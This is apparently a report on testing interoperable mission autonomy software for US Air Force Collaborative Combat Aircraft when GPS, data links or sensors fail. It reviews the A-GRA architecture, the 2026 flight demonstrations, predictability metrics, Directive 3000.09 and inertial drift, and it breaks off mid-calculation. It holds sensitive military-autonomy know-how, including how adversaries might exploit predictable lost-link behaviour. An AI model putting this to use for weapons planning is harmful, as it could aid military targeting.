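# Testing whether interoperable aircraft autonomy software behaves predictably when GPS, data links and sensors fail

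## Mission software, flight software and the architecture that joins them

Interoperable aircraft autonomy is software that can fly a mission on uncrewed aircraft from more than one manufacturer. Manufacturers traditionally supplied a drone's airframe and software as one product. The US Air Force now buys the two separately for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, in which uncrewed jets will fly with crewed fighters. It also publishes the interface that lets one company's software run on another's aircraft.

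Autonomy software relies on a position from GPS (used here for all satellite navigation), messages over a data link, and sensor readings. In wartime some of these will be missing, late or contradictory. Two products that fly the same pattern with good inputs may then behave differently. If the link drops, one may circle and wait for it to return while the other heads home, and a fighter pilot who trained with the first will not expect the second to leave. Anyone specifying or testing that behaviour must first know which piece of software makes each decision and which company wrote it.

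### Two layers

Each CCA carries two layers of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying and carries out manoeuvres on request. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who heads the Air Force's buying of fighters and advanced aircraft, described it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". It is specific to one airframe, because how far a control surface must move depends on the aircraft's shape, weight and speed. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out tactics for these aircraft, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". It chooses what the aircraft does to carry out its task, such as where to search, which way to turn at the end of a leg and when to go home.

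In a modern fighter, the pilot uses the stick to send commands to a computer, which works out how far to move the control surfaces. Mission autonomy roughly takes the pilot's place, and no remote pilot flies the aircraft. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, one of the two original CCA prototypes, told Janes that the aircraft manages its own flight controls and throttle while an operator monitors it. Companies name the layers slightly differently. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), written for the software company Shield AI, calls the lower layer "platform autonomy".

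### From an order to a control surface

The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (February 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had directed an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone that often stands in for a CCA in tests, to fly combat air patrols and adjust its waypoints. In an earlier flight with the same two aircraft types, the pilot used a tablet in the cockpit, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). An order such as "patrol this area" gets from the tablet to the drone's control surfaces in roughly the following steps, though makers differ in the details.

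When the pilot marks an area and presses send, the fighter transmits a short structured message containing the corners of the area, a band of altitudes, a start time and perhaps a line the drone must not cross. The Air Force has a standard for messages at this level. *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*, a page on Open Arsenal, the service's public portal for such documents, describes the standard as covering both commands and situational-awareness data.

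Mission autonomy on the drone then has to turn an area into a path. It picks a pattern based on the aircraft's position, fuel, teammates and any closed airspace. Autonodyne's vendor catalogue, *Autonomy Behaviors*, lists circles, figure-8s and racetracks as ways to loiter at a given place. The pilot's order doesn't specify which one to use, so two products can both follow it and fly different patterns.

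Suppose the software picks a racetrack, two straight legs joined by half-circle turns. It sends flight autonomy a series of requests: hold this heading, height and speed, then turn left with a radius of 5 kilometres. Flight autonomy calculates the bank angle φ, which in a level turn satisfies tan φ = v²/(gr), where v is the speed, r the radius and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a radius of 5 kilometres, the bank angle is about 39 degrees. Flight autonomy checks this against the aircraft's limits, rolls the aircraft with the control surfaces, and holds its height and speed with the tail and throttle. It then measures the result and corrects it many times a second.

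Flight autonomy also sends the mission software the aircraft's position, speed, attitude, fuel and faults. It also reports whether it could carry out the mission software's commands, which is easy to overlook. If flight autonomy limits bank to 30 degrees, the tightest turn at the same speed has a radius of about 7 kilometres, and the racetrack becomes about 4 kilometres wider. The aircraft is safe, but it may leave the area it was supposed to patrol unless the mission software receives that report and plans again.

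Failures affect this chain at different points. A dead data link keeps new orders from reaching mission autonomy but does not affect flight autonomy. A failed airspeed sensor affects flight autonomy first. A false satellite position can leave the aircraft stable, because roll, pitch and airspeed come mainly from other instruments, so the aircraft may fly a smooth, safe racetrack pattern over the wrong area.

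### Why a government buys the layers apart

The Air Force's reasons for separating the two layers are at least as much commercial as technical. If one firm owns both, the service has to go back to that firm for every change, which procurement officials call vendor lock. Software also ages faster than airframes. Bradley says a hardware upgrade takes years and a software upgrade on a standard architecture takes weeks. He works for a company that sells the software, but it is hard to dispute that software is quicker to upgrade. With the layers separate, the service can hold a competition for each and replace the mission software while keeping the aircraft.

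The idea is older than the CCA programme. Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory project, put the same autonomy software on two different drones in 2021, a Kratos Mako and a General Atomics Avenger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that both responded to navigation commands and stayed within their assigned airspace and performance limits.

The U.S. Air Force had no agreed way to connect the software layers. Its briefing slides (2024) describe more than twenty years of effort and dozens of open standards, which programme offices and industry groups had developed with minimal contact between them. The slides propose government reference architectures as the remedy. A reference architecture is a common specification that different vendors build to. It defines the parts of a system, what each is responsible for, and the interfaces and standards that connect them, whereas a single standard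 might fix only the format of a radar message.

### The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture

The architecture that matters for CCA is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the US government owns. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* traces it back to at least 2024. The U.S. Air Force slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) describe how the work is divided. The aircraft maker builds a vehicle that complies with A-GRA and supplies the flight autonomy. A mission autonomy provider writes compliant software for the tactical and mission-level functions, which the aircraft maker then integrates into the vehicle. So when a mission product behaves oddly on one airframe, the cause may be the product, the maker's flight autonomy or the maker's integration work, and an investigator will need records from both companies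 to identify it.

The Air Force announced the public release of A-GRA on 28 July 2026, together with a companion architecture for mission systems such as sensors (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Industry and developers can get the documents through the Open Arsenal portal, which opens the interface to firms without a CCA contract.

Some of the official claims for A-GRA are more optimistic than the reported experience. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says that software can move between platforms "in hours rather than months". In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Shield AI puts the time for a new platform at weeks. Anduril's release on putting Shield AI's software into the YFQ-44A, reprinted in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), describes close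 joint work over "the past several months". An Air Force colonel said that engineers had cut a four-month swap to under five hours, but Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, reports that this swap involved a human-machine interface and that the evidence came from the lab.

According to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness", the formal judgement that an aircraft is safe to fly. This claim has the most bearing on testing, but the 2025 slides made a weaker one, that A-GRA "minimizes" such impacts. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* explains the reasoning: the Air Force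 can specify which parts of the software are flight-certified and keep them largely unchanged while developers add the rest.

That works to the extent that flight autonomy catches every dangerous request. Requests that would overstress or stall the aircraft are easy to catch. A gentle turn towards a mountain is harder, as is a patrol that continues until the aircraft has too little fuel to reach a runway, because neither breaks a structural limit. Whether flight autonomy stops those requests depends on what the maker put into it, so the stronger wording has to be shown to hold for each aircraft and can't be inferred from the architecture alone.

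Even where the claim is true, its scope is limited. An update could change the aircraft's response to a lost link from returning to base to holding in place, without changing any certified code. Airworthiness would be unaffected, but the crews who fly with that aircraft would have a wingman that behaves differently than it did before the update.

### The 2026 demonstrations

On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had validated A-GRA across two airframes and two software vendors. Its statement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, said semi-autonomous flight tests had started with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and with Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A. However, Defense One reported at the time that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet made a joint CCA flight. They made their first on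 24 February, and Anduril switched to its own product, Lattice, during the same sortie, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

Northrop Grumman has also swapped autonomy software in flight on Talon IQ, a testbed on the Model 437 aircraft. A joint release from Shield AI (2026) and Northrop describes a flight in which Hivemind took control and was then replaced by Northrop's own Prism software. *Northrop Grumman demonstrates mid-flight autonomy software swap on Talon IQ testbed* (Prus) describes another flight, with software from Applied Intuition and Accelint.

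| Date | Aircraft | Mission software | What happened | Conditions reported | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MQ-20 | TacACE and Hivemind | Change of software in flight | None | General Atomics |
| February 2026 | YFQ-42A | Sidekick | Ground operator sent commands for more than four hours | Commands came from a ground station; no degradation mentioned | General Atomics |
| 24 February 2026 | YFQ-44A | Hivemind, then Lattice | Both completed the same test points in one flight | No degradation mentioned | ASDNews |
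| Announced 19 March 2026 | Talon IQ | Hivemind, then Prism | Hivemind flew patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres | No degradation mentioned | Shield AI |
| Not stated | Talon IQ | Prism, then Applied Intuition and Accelint | Changes between individual "skills" in flight | No degradation mentioned | Prus |

These flights show that mission software from an outside company can command several types of aircraft through a common interface, and that control can pass from one product to another in flight. Hivemind's flights are the better evidence of portability, since Shield AI built none of the aircraft in the table. Lattice on an Anduril jet and Prism on a Northrop testbed are easier cases, because the same company wrote both the mission software and the flight software.

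The flights offer much less evidence on whether different products behave alike. The two February pairings differ in both aircraft and software, so a difference in behaviour could come from either. The YFQ-44A sortie is more useful because it repeated the test points on the same aircraft with different software. But Anduril's release reports only that both products completed the test points, which they could have done while flying quite differently. It gives no tracks, timings or deviations from which a reader could judge how closely they matched.

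The competing software suites had also flown on fewer of the manufacturers' aircraft than some accounts suggest. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that both suites had flown aircraft from both manufacturers, and Open Arsenal restated this as a claim about the manufacturers' prototypes. But according to the body of the magazine's article, Hivemind had flown General Atomics' older MQ-20 and had flown the company's CCA only in simulation. The article mentions no flight of Sidekick on an Anduril aircraft.

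The tasks were also elementary. Jensen compared the software to a student pilot and said it must first show that it can stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft. A Collins manager told FlightGlobal that the company was then concentrating on "aviating and navigating", with tactical uses to follow. Jensen has also said, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, that the mission products and platforms are "not equal". He meant this as a reason to learn each one's strengths, but it is also a reason for testers not to assume that one product's results apply to another.

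Later tests involved harder flying. Air Force Materiel Command lists a July test in which a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air in October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes CCAs under Hivemind flying in formation and using beyond-visual-range tactics in November. Four of the aircraft are now in their largest evaluations to date, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. However, success at harder tasks is little evidence of how the software will perform when its inputs get worse.

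### Whether anyone reported degraded inputs

None of the accounts in the table reports a loss of GPS, a weakened or broken data link, or a failed sensor, whether accidental or deliberate. During the four-hour Sidekick flight, a ground operator was sending the aircraft commands, so the link must have been working for at least much of the time.

A few phrases in the public record could be misread as reports of tests with failed inputs. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) mentions "mid-mission updates", which means new orders. Bradley writes that Hivemind executes its task where "the datalink goes dark", but he is describing the product and cites no test. The Air Force said that a 2026 exercise with the YFQ-44A had refined procedures for a "contested environment". Its *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative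 Combat Aircraft program* uses that phrase to refer to deploying and sustaining the aircraft, and Defence Industry Europe describes work from dispersed sites with little equipment and few people.

The closest thing to a report of degraded flight concerns a different aircraft, the Airbus DT25 target drone. Defense Daily relays Shield AI's statement that Hivemind, on a DT25 in Norway, tracked another aircraft in "permissive and degraded environments". The statement does not specify what was degraded, by how much, or what the software did differently as a result.

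The lack of any mention of a test in a press release is weak evidence that nobody ran it, because companies announce successes and the Air Force has reasons not to disclose how its aircraft cope with interference. Anduril's release mentions many software-in-the-loop simulations, in which the real software flies a simulated aircraft, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which add the real computers. Some of those may well have included failures. But a buyer or an allied air force relying only on the public announcements has no results for any of these products under any of these failures.

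### The contracts

The Air Force has moved from prototypes to production. On 17 June 2026, it chose both original prototypes, now the FQ-42 and FQ-44, for the programme's first increment (Mehta and Marrow, 2026, *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). The service wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*).

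The Air Force has not yet chosen a primary software provider and plans to name one by summer 2027. Six companies hold places in a six-year contract pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. Anduril's Lattice is now a funded contender, although it was not under consideration for this increment when it flew in February.

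Even after naming a primary provider, the Air Force can license software from any of the six vendors at any point in the six years. With two airframes, that makes twelve possible pairings, not counting software versions. Every vendor must comply with A-GRA throughout. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for a combat capability that matches operators' needs and feedback, but its announcement gives no criterion for how the software should behave when its inputs fail.

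## How predictable behaviour is defined and measured

Most operators would probably say they need predictable mission software, but "predictable" has several meanings. A vendor may call its software predictable because it does the same thing in every simulation, but that is little help to a pilot who can't guess what the software will do.

Published work on military AI mostly treats predictability at a general level. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure it by how well someone can answer "what will an AI system do?" They apply the term to both correct and incorrect outcomes, so a sensible action that nobody expected is still a failure of predictability. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) sets a stricter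 standard, that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. He also asks what level of predictability is appropriate for a given use, which suggests that no single threshold will suit every weapon. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability and reliability separately.

UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) attributes some unpredictable outcomes to the quality and availability of data. This probably refers mostly to training data, but losing an input in flight can also make outcomes unpredictable.

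These definitions don't specify who is making the prediction or what they know. A tester has to decide both before measuring predictability, because an engineer with the source code and a recording of every input can answer Taddeo's question far better than a fighter pilot with a tablet.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

| Property | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Do the same inputs give the same behaviour? | Spread over repeated runs |
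| Bounded | Does behaviour stay within stated limits? | Rate of limit violations |
| Consistent | Do different vendors' products choose the same contingency behaviour? | Agreement between products |
| Foreseeable | Can a trained operator say beforehand what the aircraft will do? | Accuracy of written forecasts |

A contingency behaviour is what the aircraft does when an input it needs is missing or unreliable. It might continue, hold in place, return to base or divert to another airfield.

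Suppose three invented products each suffer a lost link, meaning all communication with the operator stops. Product A compares the fuel on board with the fuel it needs to get home in the current wind. It holds if it has more than 12 minutes of fuel to spare, and otherwise returns. This behaviour is repeatable, and it is bounded as long as the drone always lands with its reserve. But the pilot can't see the drone's wind estimate, so when the fuel is near the threshold, the pilot can't tell whether it will hold or return.

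Product B waits 60 seconds and then flies straight home, even through closed airspace. A pilot can easily foresee this behaviour, and it is repeatable, but it isn't bounded. Product C also flies home and avoids closed airspace, but it finds its route by trying random candidates, so its path differs from run to run. Its behaviour is bounded, and foreseeable to anyone who only needs to know that it is coming back. Its path is not repeatable, which matters to a controller trying to keep other aircraft clear of it.

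If fuel is low, all three products return, so a tester would record perfect agreement. With plenty of fuel, A holds while B and C leave.

### Repeated runs

To measure repeatability, a tester runs the same software version many times on the same recorded inputs. For a choice such as hold or return, the measure is the share of runs that ended in the most common choice. For a quantity such as the delay before turning home, it is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. A pilot can plan around an average delay of 60 seconds with a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation is 20, the software might be turning at 40 seconds in half the runs and at 80 in the rest. The average and standard deviation don't show this pattern, so testers should also look at the individual runs.

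Identical inputs can produce different behaviour because some planners draw random numbers and programs running in parallel may finish in a different order each time. Developers often fix the random numbers in simulation to make faults easier to trace, but this removes some of the variation that would occur in flight. The runs used to measure predictability should therefore use the flight settings.

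Repeating a test with identical inputs also misses a kind of unpredictability that crews will notice. Product A holds when it has 12.1 minutes of spare fuel and returns when it has 11.9. Its choice would not vary in an exact replay, yet two sorties that look identical to the pilot could end differently. A tester can find such thresholds by varying each input by about its sensor's normal error and counting how often the choice changes.

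### Limit violations

For boundedness, the buyer writes down the limits before the test. These might include the edges of the area, a minimum height, a fuel reserve at landing and the longest acceptable delay between losing an input and responding to it. The violation rate is the share of runs with at least one breach, so 3 in 200 is 1.5 per cent. Zero breaches in a small number of runs is weak evidence that the true rate is low.

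The choice of denominator can make a product look better than it is. One violation in a four-hour flight with a single lost link is a low rate per hour but a 100 per cent rate per lost link. For degraded behaviour, the rate per failure is usually more informative. Recording how close the aircraft came to each limit is also useful, because a product that always lands one minute above its reserve has the same violation rate as one that always lands fifteen minutes above it.

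A product can reach a rate of zero by sending the aircraft home at the first sign of trouble, so the rate means little without the share of missions completed. Boundedness can also come from a run-time monitor outside the product, a simple and separately checked program that can override the mission software when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. The override keeps the aircraft within its limits but may surprise the pilot.

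### Agreement between products

Suppose two products fly 100 matched degraded runs. In each matched pair, both face the same failure at the same point in the same mission on the same simulated aircraft. These invented results show how often each combination of choices occurred:

| | Second product continues | Second product holds | Second product returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product continues | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
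| First product holds | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| First product returns | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

The products chose the same behaviour in 60 + 6 + 16 = 82 runs. Some of that agreement would arise even if neither product's choice had anything to do with the other's, simply because both continue so often. If each kept its own shares but chose independently, they would match with probability

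0.60 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.44.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen devised to compare two people sorting the same cases into categories, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.82 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.68.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one widely used scale, 0.68 counts as "substantial", though the scale's cut-offs are conventions unrelated to aircraft.

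If the 60 runs in which both products continued were all short gaps in GPS and the other 40 were all lost links, the products agreed in only 22 of the 40 lost-link runs, or 55 per cent. The first product held in half of those runs and the second in a quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.10. Agreement on lost links is therefore only slightly better than chance, even though agreement across all 100 runs is "substantial".

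The overall figure also depends on the mix of runs. If the tester adds 300 more short GPS gaps and both products continue in all of them, raw agreement rises from 82 to 95.5 per cent and kappa from 0.68 to about 0.76, though neither product has changed. A buyer should therefore ask for agreement separately for each kind of failure. The tester must report the raw counts as well as kappa, because kappa is sometimes undefined for a single kind of failure. In the GPS runs, for example, both products always continue, so chance agreement is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

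Aircraft in the same category can also behave differently. Two that both "hold" may be circling 40 kilometres apart, and two that both "return" may leave five minutes apart, so the definition of a match needs a tolerance for place and time. Unweighted kappa treats every mismatch as equally serious. Weighted kappa lets the buyer count a mismatch between "continue" and "return" as worse than one between "hold" and "return", but someone has to choose the weights, preferably before seeing the results.

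Agreement is also no evidence that either product is right. Suppose that in 12 of the 60 GPS runs the gap lasted so long that the specification required the aircraft to return, but both products continued. They would agree in every GPS run and both be wrong in a fifth of them. Kappa came from settings in which nobody had the correct answer and agreement between judges was the best substitute. Here the buyer can write down the required behaviour for each run in advance, score each product against it, and separately count the runs in which both made the same mistake.

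### Forecasts by operators

Testing foreseeability requires human operators. Before each run, an operator who has finished the normal training gets the information that would be available in the cockpit, including any failure the cockpit would show. The operator writes down what they expect the aircraft to do and roughly when, and someone else scores the prediction after the run. Operators record their predictions beforehand because people who have just watched an aircraft turn for home tend to remember having expected it.

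The simplest score is the share of forecasts that were right, but it needs a baseline. The second product in the table continues in 60 runs out of 100, so an operator who knows nothing about it can score 60 per cent by always writing "continue".

Operators can also give a probability for each action, which distinguishes confident wrong predictions from uncertain ones. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, counted as 1 for the action the aircraft took and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. An operator who gives a 70 per cent chance of return, 20 per cent of hold and 10 per cent of continue scores 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14 if the aircraft returns. If it holds, the score is 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14.

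Forecasts can also measure how much harder the aircraft becomes to predict when its software is swapped. A pilot who had learned the first product perfectly and expected the second to behave the same way would be right exactly when the two products agree. They agree in 82 of the 100 runs, but in only 22 of the 40 lost-link runs. An untrained person who always forecast "return" would do better on the lost-link runs, getting 30 of the 40 right.

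Forecasting the drone's behaviour also matters most when the link is lost, because the pilot may then have only an expectation of what the drone will do until it comes into view or a sensor detects it. While the link works, the pilot can see that the drone has turned and command it to turn back.

Using a vendor's own test pilots can distort these tests, because they will forecast better than a squadron's crews. Showing operators each result can also distort them, because the operators will improve as the test goes on. That improvement is useful to know about, but it shouldn't count towards a newly trained crew's score. Holland Michel's demand for intelligible reasons suggests also asking operators to explain their forecasts. An operator who correctly writes "return" because "it always returns" has misunderstood Product A and will be wrong when it has more fuel.

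### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets themselves, and semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it applies to a CCA carrying missiles but not to a surveillance drone running the same mission software.

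The directive does not define predictability, but several of its requirements are similar to the properties above. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a system will function as anticipated in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. The directive's definition of failure covers degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (false signals), so a product that works only with good inputs would not meet the standard.

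Its clearest behavioural rule is that a system must complete an engagement within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The operator can't supply that input during a lost link, so the system must then end the engagement. The rule doesn't cover whether the aircraft should hold, return home or continue its patrol afterwards.

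The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Training must also cover how the autonomy works and its limits, including under enemy action. The directive doesn't call for forecast tests, which would be a direct way to check whether that training had worked.

It does not require different vendors' products to behave alike, and each review it sets up covers a single weapon system. Weapons that pick their own targets generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Replacing one company's mission software with another's could well require new approval for this reason. A new or revised operating state, which would presumably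 include a new degraded mode, can also lead to extra testing.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of this and leaves thresholds and testable requirements to department officials. Human Rights Watch (2023) similarly objected that the text doesn't define the appropriate level, or who decides it, in its best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Outsiders also can't easily learn from past decisions, because officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

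Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon can't satisfy this requirement by never engaging anything. The same reasoning applies to a drone that returns to base whenever a reading looks odd.

These requirements come from the January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest version in March 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, so anyone writing a contract should check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 one.

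The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness is the closest of these to handling degraded inputs, and the memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance even outside intended operating conditions. But a product could meet that definition by doing things its operators never expected. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which operators can't do when the link is lost. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would at least stop a vendor from quietly changing a drone's lost-link response in a routine update.

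There is also pressure to widen the directive's scope. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that people still take "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or the munition, when the software that commands it may be making the decision. They want the definition to cover that software. If a separate company supplies an aircraft's mission software, this could make the software subject to review, as well as the armed aircraft it flies. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The lawmakers were concerned about AI that generates target lists or operational plans, so it is unclear how much of a drone's own route planning the change would cover.

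### Whether products should behave alike

The directive doesn't require different products to behave consistently, so a buyer has to decide whether to pay for consistency. The argument for paying is that people and other aircraft have to act on what a drone does. A pilot could encounter any of the twelve pairings of airframe and software. If two drones flying together lose their links at the same moment, and one holds while the other climbs to return home, they have to stay out of each other's way without being able to communicate.

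One objection is that variety limits shared failures. Suppose each product mishandles 5 per cent of lost links. Two aircraft running identical software may both fail in the same 5 per cent of cases, or 1 in 20. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only 1 in 400 cases (0.05 × 0.05), although the average number of aircraft that fail would be the same. Real products' failures won't be fully independent, because vendors who build to one specification and practise against similar simulated failures can overlook the same problems.

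This is a good argument for buying from several vendors, but a weaker one for letting them choose different contingency behaviours, since two products can both return to base using unrelated code. The case for different behaviours is somewhat stronger when the required behaviour is itself a mistake. For example, if every drone returns to base when it loses its link, and a whole formation loses its links together, the drones may all reach the same runway short of fuel.

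Critics can also argue that a required response weakens competition. If the specification requires "return", a vendor gains nothing from software that could safely finish the patrol without a link. Bondar and Mande describe dependence on a continuous link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, so this may be the ability an air force most wants to buy. A buyer could keep the incentive by requiring a common default and letting vendors offer a better response as a named option, which crews would learn before using it. Tests could then compare the extra missions completed with any fall in the accuracy of crews' forecasts. Even without such options, vendors would have plenty of room to compete on how well their software navigates while holding, because the specification can require a hold without setting that level of performance.

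The objection about adversaries is harder to answer. If every aircraft is known to return home when its link fails, an opponent who can break the links can clear a patrol area without firing a shot. In a letter about the directive's update, Senator Gallego (2026) raised the related concern that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded hastily.

Differences between vendors' products are a poor way to stop an opponent predicting what an aircraft will do. The opponent may learn which product flies on which aircraft, while the pilot still has to remember how every product behaves. Choosing the lost-link response at random would make the aircraft unpredictable to the pilot as well. It makes more sense for the crew to select the response before take-off from a short list that every product carries out in the same way, so that only the crew knows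 what the aircraft will do, at least at first. An opponent who watches enough flights may still work out which response crews usually pick, and nobody can change the selection once the link is down.

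## Loss of GPS

An aircraft that has to hold or fly home when its link fails needs its position, which normally comes from GPS. The receiver also supplies velocity and time. Mission autonomy software uses these to follow a route and stay inside a boundary, and to calculate other quantities such as wind. It estimates wind by subtracting the aircraft's velocity through the air from its velocity over the ground. Without GPS, the ground velocity gets steadily less accurate, and so does the wind estimate. Product A in the earlier example compared its fuel with what it needed to get home in the current wind, so losing GPS could change what it does when the link fails, even though GPS isn't part of its lost-link rule.

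The aircraft also uses its own position to calculate the coordinates of everything its camera or radar detects. If that position is wrong by 300 metres, every target location it passes on will be wrong by about as much.

The loss of GPS time is easier to overlook than the loss of position. *Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment* (García Samartín, Ferrero Micó and colleagues, 2026) describes satellite navigation as a main reference for both, and as an input to the communications that drone swarms and mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft rely on. When GPS stops, each aircraft's clock runs on its own. A clock that gains one part in a million is 3.6 milliseconds fast after an hour. An aircraft at 200 metres per second travels only 0.7 metres in 3.6 milliseconds, so the effect on navigation is small, but radios that take turns on a shared channel may need their clocks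 to agree more closely. If they do, a GPS failure can cause a data-link failure some time later.

### Absent, poor and false signals

When the GPS signal is lost, the receiver reports that it has no position. The software can detect this within about a second and start a timer.

A poor GPS signal still produces positions, but they scatter or arrive with gaps between them. García Samartín and colleagues give dense foliage and streets between tall buildings as causes, besides deliberate interference. It is difficult to specify when a poor signal counts as lost. One product may ignore a three-second gap, while another enters a degraded mode at every gap and leaves it when the next position arrives.

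A false GPS signal produces wrong positions that still arrive on time, look smooth and carry good quality figures. The clock may be wrong too, since the receiver takes the time from the same signals. No event triggers a mode change, so the software can detect the problem only by comparing GPS with another source.

The obvious test, switching off the receiver, covers only the easiest form of GPS loss. Two products could behave the same way in every such test and still behave quite differently when the GPS signal is poor or false.

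### How inertial error grows

With no usable GPS, the aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, which calculates position from accelerometer and gyroscope measurements. The software uses the rotation measured by the gyroscopes to track which way the accelerometers point. It then subtracts gravity from the measured acceleration, adds up the result over time to get velocity, and adds up velocity over time to get position. This needs no outside signal, but the sensors' errors also accumulate.

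Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, known as its bias. After a time t the velocity error is bt. Integrating once more gives the position error:

½ b t².

A gyroscope error takes a longer route. If the gyroscope drifts at a rate d, the software's idea of "level" is wrong by an angle dt, so it subtracts gravity in slightly the wrong direction. That leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about gdt, and integrating twice gives a position error of

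⅙ g d t³.

The US Air Force Academy course text *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* calls this indirect route, through gyroscope drift, the more dangerous one. A drift of 1 degree per hour adds only about 14 metres of position error in two minutes but about 1,700 metres in ten, because the error grows with the cube of time. According to *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer VectorNav, this is why people usually judge an inertial system by its gyroscopes first.

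Both formulas treat the Earth as flat, and they fail after a while. Blum (2023), in *Inertial Sensor Performance Revisited*, a doctoral thesis from Munich, found that they match the fuller equations for about ten minutes. After that the Earth's curvature matters. As the estimated position drifts, the software's calculated direction of "down" turns with it, and this produces a false acceleration that pulls the estimate back. The error swings to and fro every 84.4 minutes, the Schuler period. For an accelerometer bias, the position error becomes

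(b/ω²)(1 − cos ωt), with ω = 2π/(84.4 minutes),

which holds for about four hours. Blum warns against using either version as a worst case, because both leave out ways in which one error feeds another. The swing also affects testing. The Academy's text recommends running drift tests for at least 85 minutes, since the result of a shorter test depends on where in the cycle it stopped.

The formulas also include only one error at a time. If the software starts with a tilt error of only 0.06 degrees, the effect is the same as a bias of one thousandth of g. And the formulas assume the bias always points the same way, which isn't true when an aircraft turns round. After one outward and one return leg of equal length, the error from a bias fixed to the airframe is half what the formula gives, so an aircraft flying a racetrack pattern can drift less than an identical one flying straight.

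### One rule on three aircraft

Suppose one mission product runs on three aircraft, with the rule "leave the area when position error may exceed 500 m". The aircraft differ only in their accelerometers, whose biases are 0.05, 1 and 5 thousandths of g. Setting ½bt² equal to 500 metres gives

t = √(1,000/b).

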